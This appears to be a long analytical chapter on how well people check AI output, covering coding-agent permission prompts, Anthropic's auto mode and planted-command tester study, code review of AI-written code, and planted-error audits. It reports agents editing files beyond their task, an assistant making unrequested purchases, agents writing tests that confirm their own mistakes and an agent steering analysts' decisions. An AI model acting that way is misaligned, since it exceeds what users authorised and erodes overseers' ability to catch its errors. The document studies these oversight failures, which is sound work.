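New cases keep appearing, so publicity and fines have not been enough to end the problem. We can't tell from the cases alone whether these measures reduced it, or by how much. To find out, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including citations that no opponent had questioned. This is easier in law than in medicine, because many filings are public and the cited decisions don't disappear after 30 days as a scribe's recordings do.

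If 4 of 400 randomly chosen briefs contained an invented case, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% after a new rule, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs from before the rule and as many from after it. Checking them all by hand would be expensive, but software could look up the cited cases and leave people to examine the ones it couldn't find.

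## Approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, change them and run commands. If a developer asks it to fix a bug, it reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and repeats until the tests pass or it needs help. People who work with coding agents often have to judge an action in seconds, just before it happens, whereas a lawyer can look up a chatbot's citations at any time before filing.

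### What a permission prompt asks

A coding agent's software can pause before an action that could do harm and show a permission prompt, which displays the proposed command for the user to accept or refuse. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent can read files in the project folder freely, but the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users can also approve some kinds of command in advance or turn off nearly all the prompts.

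An approval prompt usually shows a command but not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Users can check the command independently by opening the script first, but from the prompt alone they learn little more than that the agent is trying to run something.

The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those, and the approval prompt was uninformative in 31, so at least six involved both. Because the collection contains only reports of damage, it can't show how often approval prompts prevented damage.

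Coding agents produce unusually large records of how people check them, because the software can log every prompt and answer. Nearly all the published records come from Anthropic, which sells the product and has a commercial interest in what they show, since an agent that rarely stops to ask for approval can take on longer tasks. One Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Independent studies are much smaller and rely on interviews, surveys and simulations.

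### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

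Anthropic suggests that the rise in automatic approval reflects a change in how people check the agent's work, rather than people giving up checking as they get used to it. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets the figures as a change in the form of oversight.

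The averages fit either explanation. Suppose experienced users never interrupt the 40% of sessions they run on automatic approval, but interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If all sessions have the same number of turns, they interrupt 9% of turns overall.

Users may also intervene less in total while interrupting more. Someone who approves commands by hand can redirect the agent by refusing one. With ten approval prompts per turn and a 3% refusal rate, about 26% of turns would contain a refusal. If Anthropic counts refusals separately from interruptions, a user who switches to automatic approval and interrupts 9% of turns would intervene much less often than before.

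Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% the user provided missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

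The study doesn't establish that individual users changed, either. Its comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before publication averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people who always wanted fewer prompts but took a while to change the setting.

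Other figures in the study show less human involvement, which does not necessarily mean worse oversight. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks take more steps.

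### What developers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

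The survey supports both explanations of Anthropic's figures. Of the respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent as it works, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. At least 9% must do both, probably for different tasks. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work described generating the code without reading it, then shipping it if it passed a test.

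These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and the researchers suspect that more than a third have become less careful. They also warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve actions when they are tired or under pressure to deliver.

### Commands and plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The rise could reflect safer commands or less careful users.

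The August figures also show that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before it starts work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. But most commands are harmless, whereas a plan can be safe and still worth rejecting because the user prefers another approach or forgot to mention a requirement. Plans also give people more to judge, since most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

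An agent can influence even people who read its plan closely. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers had the agent argue for one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The analysts followed the agent's preference in 86% of decisions, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

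Many Claude Code users had already turned off many of the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. For 43% of users, the rule covered any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts people still saw.

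### A dangerous command among the routine ones

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

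Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company's totals give this breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
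| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. At their overall refusal rate, they would have refused about 16. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers may have become less attentive, but those who reached that many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. The decline also happened within one session, and attention may recover by the next morning, so it can't show whether people check less carefully after months with an agent.

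The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. They had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may read more carefully than usual, and the planted commands were more obvious than many real mistakes. Developers at work could therefore catch either more or less than 13.6%. Anthropic also used the study to support a product decision it announced in the same article.

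People can do much better under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

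Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and participants should have refused more than a third. But buying a lounge pass is a different kind of mistake from running a destructive command, and some participants may have wanted the pass. The two results therefore don't show how much people would improve at checking coding agents if the prompts were better.

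Fewer prompts might also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe, because people tire and stop reading. Yan's results don't show a benefit from asking less, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. When an AI model screened the actions and showed participants only ten, including all seven that went too far, they blocked those seven 53.9% of the time.

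Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of excessive actions.

### An automated check replaces the prompts

Anthropic introduced the automated check in March 2026 as an optional setting called auto mode. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), the check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

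On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans, though users who had already chosen another default kept it. Enterprise customers still had to turn auto mode on themselves. In October the company announced that it would make the same change in most of its other Claude apps. It still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that real customers depend on.

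Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the tester study because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage will be lower even if the agent does just as much damage.

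In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison called confirmation fatigue real and agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares five commercial agents and criticises the choice that companies give users, which is often between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that users may have little or no control over. Anthropic does let organisations add their own rules to its automated check.

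Permission prompts also take up time. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic found in research on its own staff that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. Removing the prompts would not eliminate all of that waiting, because people also have to read results and decide what to do next.

### Whether the change loses any oversight

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* argued after the March announcement that people were not providing a meaningful check. It relied on the 93% approval rate, but the tester study is better evidence. For people who check the way those testers did, replacing the approval prompts removes very little oversight. It mostly removes the appearance of oversight, which has some value because a manager who sees that a person approved every command may believe that someone read them.

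Auto mode could leave a careful reviewer worse off, because someone who catches 95% of dangerous commands by hand would catch more than the automated check did in Anthropic's test. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The tester study can't show how many people are that careful, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Perhaps about one tester in seven would refuse every such command, or all of them would refuse one occasionally.

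Prompts can also alert users to actions that are unwanted but not dangerous. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. A user who reads the prompts could notice this as it happens. The automated check mainly looks for destructive or irreversible actions and actions that reach outside the user's systems, so it may let such edits through. The user would then find them only when reviewing the finished code.

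People who rarely see prompts will get less practice at judging commands. They may still have to judge them when auto mode hands control back after repeated blocks, or when they follow Anthropic's advice about production systems. Airline pilots had a similar problem with navigation, which they seldom did without the flight computer. People who approve prompts without reading them get little practice anyway, so the loss matters most for those who used to read them.

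Human refusals have also helped Anthropic find out what its automated check misses. For the March launch, the company tested the check on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user authorised, and it missed 17%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With fewer people answering prompts, Anthropic will have fewer refusals to learn from and will have to rely more on reports of damage and on dangerous commands it plants itself.

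## Reviewing AI-written code

A developer answers a permission prompt about one step while an agent is still working. Code review happens after the change is finished, when a colleague decides whether it should become part of the product. The reviewer sees the whole change and can take hours over it. Software teams relied on code review long before AI and keep detailed records of it, so researchers can study what happened as AI began to write more of the code.

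### What code review was for

A developer who finishes a change submits it as a pull request, which shows colleagues the lines she added and removed. One or more reviewers read the change, comment on particular lines and ask for corrections. Once a reviewer approves it, the developer merges it into the team's shared code. Automated tests usually run alongside the review to check that the new code gives the expected results on chosen inputs.

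Finding defects is only one purpose of code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the code. A review that finds no mistakes can therefore still be worth the time. Someone who reviews a change to the payment system, for example, may learn enough to repair it when its author is on holiday.

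Before AI, the developer who wrote a change normally understood it, and a second person checked it in review. When an agent writes the code, the developer may submit it without reading it closely, leaving the reviewer as the first person to do so. If the reviewer doesn't read it closely either, the records still show an author and an approval, even though nobody has checked the code.

### One AI company, 2025 to 2026

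*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. On average, staff used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. They generally worked with Claude step by step and checked what it produced, especially when mistakes would have serious consequences. They preferred to delegate tasks whose results were easy to check.

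Some engineers worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision": supervising Claude takes coding skill, which people may lose by relying on Claude. One engineer occasionally solved a problem by hand to maintain their skills, even though they knew Claude could do it. Some radiotherapy staff kept up manual planning for the same reason. Other engineers were less concerned. One admitted to losing skills but expected to regain them if needed.

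The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. Respondents may also have understood "fully delegate" differently, with some including work that needed a light check. Logs from Claude Code show the direction of change more clearly. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Tasks also became harder over that period.

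In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Claude was writing between 70% and 90% of the company's code. By the middle of the year Anthropic put the share at over 80% of merged code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had become the limit on how much Anthropic's engineers could produce.

In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, described how her team changed its approach to code review. The old norm was "Humans review everything." Under the new norm, Claude handles style, bugs and tests, and people review changes in areas where their expertise matters, such as legal risk, security-sensitive code and product design. Fung expects the balance to keep shifting as models improve.

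As with difficult radiotherapy cases, this depends on recognising in advance which changes need an expert. A new login page obviously needs a security expert, but a small change to how the software stores dates may not seem to need one, even if it stops old passwords from expiring.

Fung also suggests three numbers for managers to track: how quickly new staff become effective, how quickly pull requests go through, and how many code changes Claude assisted with. All three could improve while reviewers missed more errors. For example, skipping review would speed up pull requests. Fung does warn managers, though, not to confuse throughput with success.

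Software now does part of the checking. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now examines all proposed code changes at Anthropic. The company tested it on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that it would have caught roughly a third of those bugs. They had all escaped the checks in place at the time, so the automated reviewer would have been a useful addition. But the test can't show how well it would replace human reviewers, because bugs that people caught in review never caused incidents and so weren't in the sample.

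### Written by AI, read by whom

The 80% figure describes who wrote the code and doesn't measure how much of it engineers reviewed. It doesn't contradict the 2025 survey, because an engineer can let Claude write nearly everything and still supervise it closely.

Other companies' figures have the same limitation. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* says this code is generated by AI "and then reviewed by human developers". The headline of Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying "approved by engineers". Neither phrase shows how closely Google's engineers read the code.

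*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", wrote that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These remarks suggest that some researchers at OpenAI have largely stopped reading code, but they don't establish how the company reviews code in general.

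### A company that doubled its output

Outside the AI laboratories, the most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there, who submitted 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

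The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably doesn't account for all of this. He's team estimated a 1.46-fold increase after comparing developers with their own earlier output and allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The table shows the effect on human review. The last column shows the later shares multiplied by 3.1, assuming the starting shares describe early 2025.

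| Human review | Share at the start | Share at the end | Pull requests at the end, for every 100 in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50% | 47% | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests in total, but on a much smaller share of them, because there were far more to review. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no other person reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated AI review covered about 19% of pull requests at the start and 84% by the end.

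Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a comment fell from 44% to 31%. The drop could mean that the code got better or that reviewers read it less carefully, and the same is true of any rise in approvals.

Changes that the company labelled as AI-authored did not get through review faster. He and colleagues compared them with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. After the June announcement, AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the decision. That time includes any days the change spent waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading.

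He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the share of pull requests merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The unmerged share therefore rose from 9% to 15%, possibly because reviewers became stricter or because developers abandoned more attempts now that AI had made them easy to produce. Either way, a stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the review that decides what to merge has changed.

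Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative because they happen after that change is merged. Their share of all pull requests declined slightly. AI-authored changes were also less likely to be reverts, but this reflects what developers used AI for and doesn't show whether AI-authored changes were undone less often.

Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests overall rose to 1.8 times. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones. He et al. found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature there. This is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves out fixes by colleagues and bugs that took longer to appear. AI's share of the company's pull requests rose most steeply after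 November 2025, so much of the AI-written code had been in use for only a few months when the study ended.

### What reviewers say has changed

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026 at a large software company that they don't name. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the study during an internship there. Of the respondents, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level questions, such as whether the design is sound and whether the change solves the right problem.

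Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools had already dealt with the small mistakes. Others had moved to the higher level because they no longer had time to read everything. The survey suggests that reviewers are under strain:

| Experience | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
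| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| A change I wanted to review was merged without me | 15% | 19% | 14% |

The differences between the last two columns are statistically significant except in the bottom row. Each comparison is based on only about 240 to 320 people, who had to remember what reviewing was like before AI. Fewer than one in ten people invited took part, and those frustrated with reviewing may have been more likely to respond.

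Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a change partly from what they knew about its author. One interviewee said that this no longer works, because even a colleague who usually writes sound code may have submitted something an agent wrote. He now feels he has to read every change as if an intern had written it. That would be reasonable for one or two changes a day, but few people can keep it up for twenty. Another interviewee said of authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

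Most respondents also used AI to review. Of those who described how, 79% used it to understand a change, and 46% had it generate comments and chose which to post. Of those who answered, 89% said they checked whether comments that AI tools had left on a change were valid. Such checks guard against false alarms, but not against bugs that the tools and their summaries do not mention.

Most respondents (78%) thought AI had improved the quality of their reviewing, while 4% thought the quality had got worse. Yet those who used AI to review found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume, probably because people with too much to review are the most likely to try it.

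Most respondents (62%) agreed that reviewing now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed. A comment teaches the author little if she pastes it into an agent and submits whatever comes back. Respondents were more divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the code base, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. One interviewee was reluctant to let his review agent run unattended because reviewing was his main way of learning what was happening in the product.

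### Open-source projects

Open-source software has public review records. Bodkin and colleagues studied more than 2,000 code repositories, mostly for AI projects. The repositories had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests in each quarter they examined. They counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it.

For changes with no detectable use of AI, the review rate stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026. For changes with signs of AI use, it was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappears when weighted by contributor, which suggests a small number of prolific people account for it. Some of the apparently human changes will also have been AI-written, because developers often leave no trace of using AI.

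The clearest difference was among 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, each with at least 300 changes merged in a single quarter. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, or about 40% when Bodkin's team looked only at projects active throughout. In early 2024 the rate was about 50%. The team chose the accounts by volume, whether or not they showed signs of AI, so some may be submitting routine updates that few teams would read closely.

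By June 2026, reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had left on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention, but the typical regular contributor was also submitting 2.8 times as much code. If the amount of reviewed code grew by about the same factor, reviewers were writing slightly more comments in total, spread over far more lines. This resembles what happened at the company studied by He and colleagues.

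These records show only what someone other than the author did, so they don't distinguish an author who read every line of her agent's code before submitting it from one who read none of it.

### What tests can miss

Some companies don't want humans to review code at all. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that StrongDM, a software company, gives its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, guidelines from OWASP, a security organisation, and Debian, which makes a free operating system, require human review of every change.

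If nobody reads the code, the team relies on automated checks, mainly tests. Unlike a tired reviewer, tests run in full every time, and they are particularly good at showing that a change has broken something that used to work. But a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. Suppose a shop gives 10% off orders of £100 or more, but an agent writes code that gives the discount only above £100. Tests with orders of £50 and £150 will pass, and customers who spend exactly £100 will pay too much.

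Tests are also a less independent check when the agent that wrote the code writes them too. If the agent misunderstood the discount rule, it may include a test confirming that a £100 order gets no discount. The code and the test will then agree, as the Royal Majesty's autopilot agreed with its GPS. A colleague who knows the shop's rule could catch the mistake by reading either the code or the test.

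Reviewers told Newman's team about changes that passed their tests and fixed the intended problem but did damage elsewhere. In one case, an AI-written fix to an email product would have broken the way people view their mail 99% of the time. The product's team noticed only after the change was in the shared code. Tests also can't show whether a change was worth making or whether the next developer will understand it.

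### Researchers and junior developers

Many people who write code have no reviewer. Scientists, for example, often write programs to analyse their own data, and mistakes in these programs have forced retractions of published papers. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers. Each account describes one occasion when a researcher used AI to write code and how they decided whether the result was acceptable.

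Just over half (52.8%) said they had run the code. Others looked at its output, read the code or inspected a graph. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. These are probably underestimates, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people explicitly wrote and treated a phrase like "I tested it" as running the code. Scientists seldom used formal tests before AI, so the figures aren't evidence that testing has declined.

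Running the code shows whether it crashes, but not whether it does the right analysis. A program that silently drops every patient with a missing blood test will run without errors and produce a plausible average. The researcher may not notice, because there is no known answer to compare it with.

Researchers who were more confident in the tool and in their own ability to do the task were also more confident that they could judge the output, but this confidence was not reliably related to how they had checked it. A manager or co-author therefore learns little about a check from how confident the researcher is, and would do better to ask what the researcher compared the result with.

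*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. They mostly said they used AI for work they could check and avoided it for work they couldn't. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do".

Their other answers fit this rule less well. Several said AI let them finish tasks in programming languages they hadn't mastered, or use software libraries that were new to them. Nearly all thought AI creates dependence, but nearly all denied being dependent themselves. The rule may be closer to how they think they should work than to how they actually work in a busy week.

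AI-written code also gets harder to follow if people learn less. Most participants said they learned more superficially with AI than by reading and by trial and error. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. A junior developer who learns this way will be able to check less of what AI produces.

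Two of the 13 described breaking the rule. One used AI to add Google Maps to a product without knowing how the connection worked. He asked a colleague to review the code and still felt uneasy. The other, on a financial project, let AI implement a business rule he didn't fully understand. The client found the mistake, and the team had to roll back operations.

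## How to test a check that has been kept, and how to keep it working

An organisation can measure a check's catch rate directly by planting known errors in the work and counting how many its staff find. Software testers already do this with programs, and nuclear reactor operators practise on simulated emergencies. The same method works for citations, clinical notes or code, as long as someone knows where the errors are.

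### Planting known errors

Suppose a law firm wants to know how well its staff check AI-drafted citations. Someone who doesn't do the checking alters 40 verified citations and mixes them into ordinary work. Staff find 34, a catch rate of 85%. With only 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%. The firm can be fairly sure that its staff catch most planted errors, but they could be missing as few as one in 14 or more than one in four.

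The person who plants the errors has to keep a list of them and remove any that staff miss before the document leaves the firm. Anthropic's tester study took a similar precaution by preventing its planted commands from running.

If staff find 30 of 40 planted errors in a second test six months later, the fall from 85% to 75% could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the firm would need to plant about 250 errors in each test. About 50 per test would be enough to detect a fall to 60%. A small firm could plant a few errors a week and compare one half-year with the next.

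The result also depends on which errors the firm plants. Suppose 28 of the 40 are invented cases and 12 are altered quotations, and staff catch all the invented cases but only six of the altered quotations. They have caught 85% of the planted errors, but if four in five of the tool's real errors are altered quotations, they would catch only about 60% in ordinary work. The firm should therefore copy errors the tool has actually made, in realistic proportions. Even then, the test won't show whether staff would notice a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

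A reviewer who rejects everything will catch all 40 errors, so the firm also has to count false alarms, meaning good citations that staff reject. Suppose one team catches 85% of errors and rejects 5% of good citations, while another catches 95% and rejects 15%. Gan and Gan recommend comparing such results with a standard index:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of good outputs rejected)

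Here *z*(*x*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *x* of the area under the curve to its left. Both teams score 2.68, so they are equally good at telling right citations from wrong ones, but the second is quicker to flag a citation as wrong. If 10 citations in 1,000 are wrong, the second team finds one more error but raises 99 more false alarms. Catching that error may justify the extra false alarms if it is a wrong drug dose, but not if it is a wrong page number.

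Staff should know that the firm runs tests, but not which documents contain planted errors. People who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully, so an announced test measures their ability rather than their usual performance. Running both announced and unannounced tests can help explain a poor result. If staff do well only in announced tests, they have the skill but may lack time or attention. If they do badly in both, they may need training.

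A test with many planted errors can also overstate how well staff catch errors in normal work, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Planting 40 errors among 200 citations would make errors far more common than staff are used to. Planting 40 among 4,000 citations, 1% of which are already wrong, would raise the error rate only to about 2%.

### False threats at airport checkpoints

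Every day, many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports use it to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance. At many European airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

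At the airport Riz à Porta's team studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images of these threats, they considered 34% unrealistic, after the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others were in places a terrorist would be unlikely to choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

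Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how well screeners find real threats. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. Real attackers may still hide weapons better than the software does.

It is less clear whether the planted images improve the detection of real threats. Laboratory findings on rare targets are a good reason to expect some benefit, and feedback may help too. But Riz à Porta and colleagues did not compare screeners who had the system with screeners who did not, and real bombs are too rare to measure how often screeners catch them. Scores on the planted images are better evidence of who needs help, because screeners who do well on them also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

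The tests also need checking. *Airport Passenger Screening*, an early review of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes a time when the agency relied on covert tests and did not yet use planted images. TSA regarded the covert tests as only a "snapshot" of screeners' ability. By 2016 it was using both methods, and a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit that year, *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used*, found problems with both.

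In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results from planted images. Some had switched the system off for long periods because it was incompatible with new X-ray machines, and some older machines couldn't upload results automatically. TSA also didn't look for national trends in the results it had. GAO recommended that airports submit the missing results by hand where necessary.

TSA covertly tests its screeners by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. In 2015 the agency concluded that earlier results from one of its two programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates probably overstated screeners' real performance. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests.

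TSA also replaces an image in its library with a harder one when nearly everyone spots it. This keeps the exercise useful, but a falling score could then reflect harder images rather than worse screeners. An organisation that wants to follow its catch rate over the years should keep the difficulty constant for at least part of the test.

### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

Sometimes a fault in the tool creates an unplanned test of the check. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 from records of earlier welfare cases, criminal justice, health and public benefits. If the score for the risk of a child being removed from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's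 approval to decline it.

The county later found that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some inputs, so the tool had shown wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each case should have had and compared it with the one the worker saw. They analysed 11,802 reports, excluding those the county had to investigate by law.

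The workers did pay attention to the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved a mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, although they still investigated about 45% of all reports.

But they often departed from scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Later outcomes also supported their choices. The agency later provided services to the family in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in this range, compared with 15% of the others.

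The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that wrongly carried a mandatory label, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. Below the highest scores, they treated cases scored too high much like correctly scored ones.

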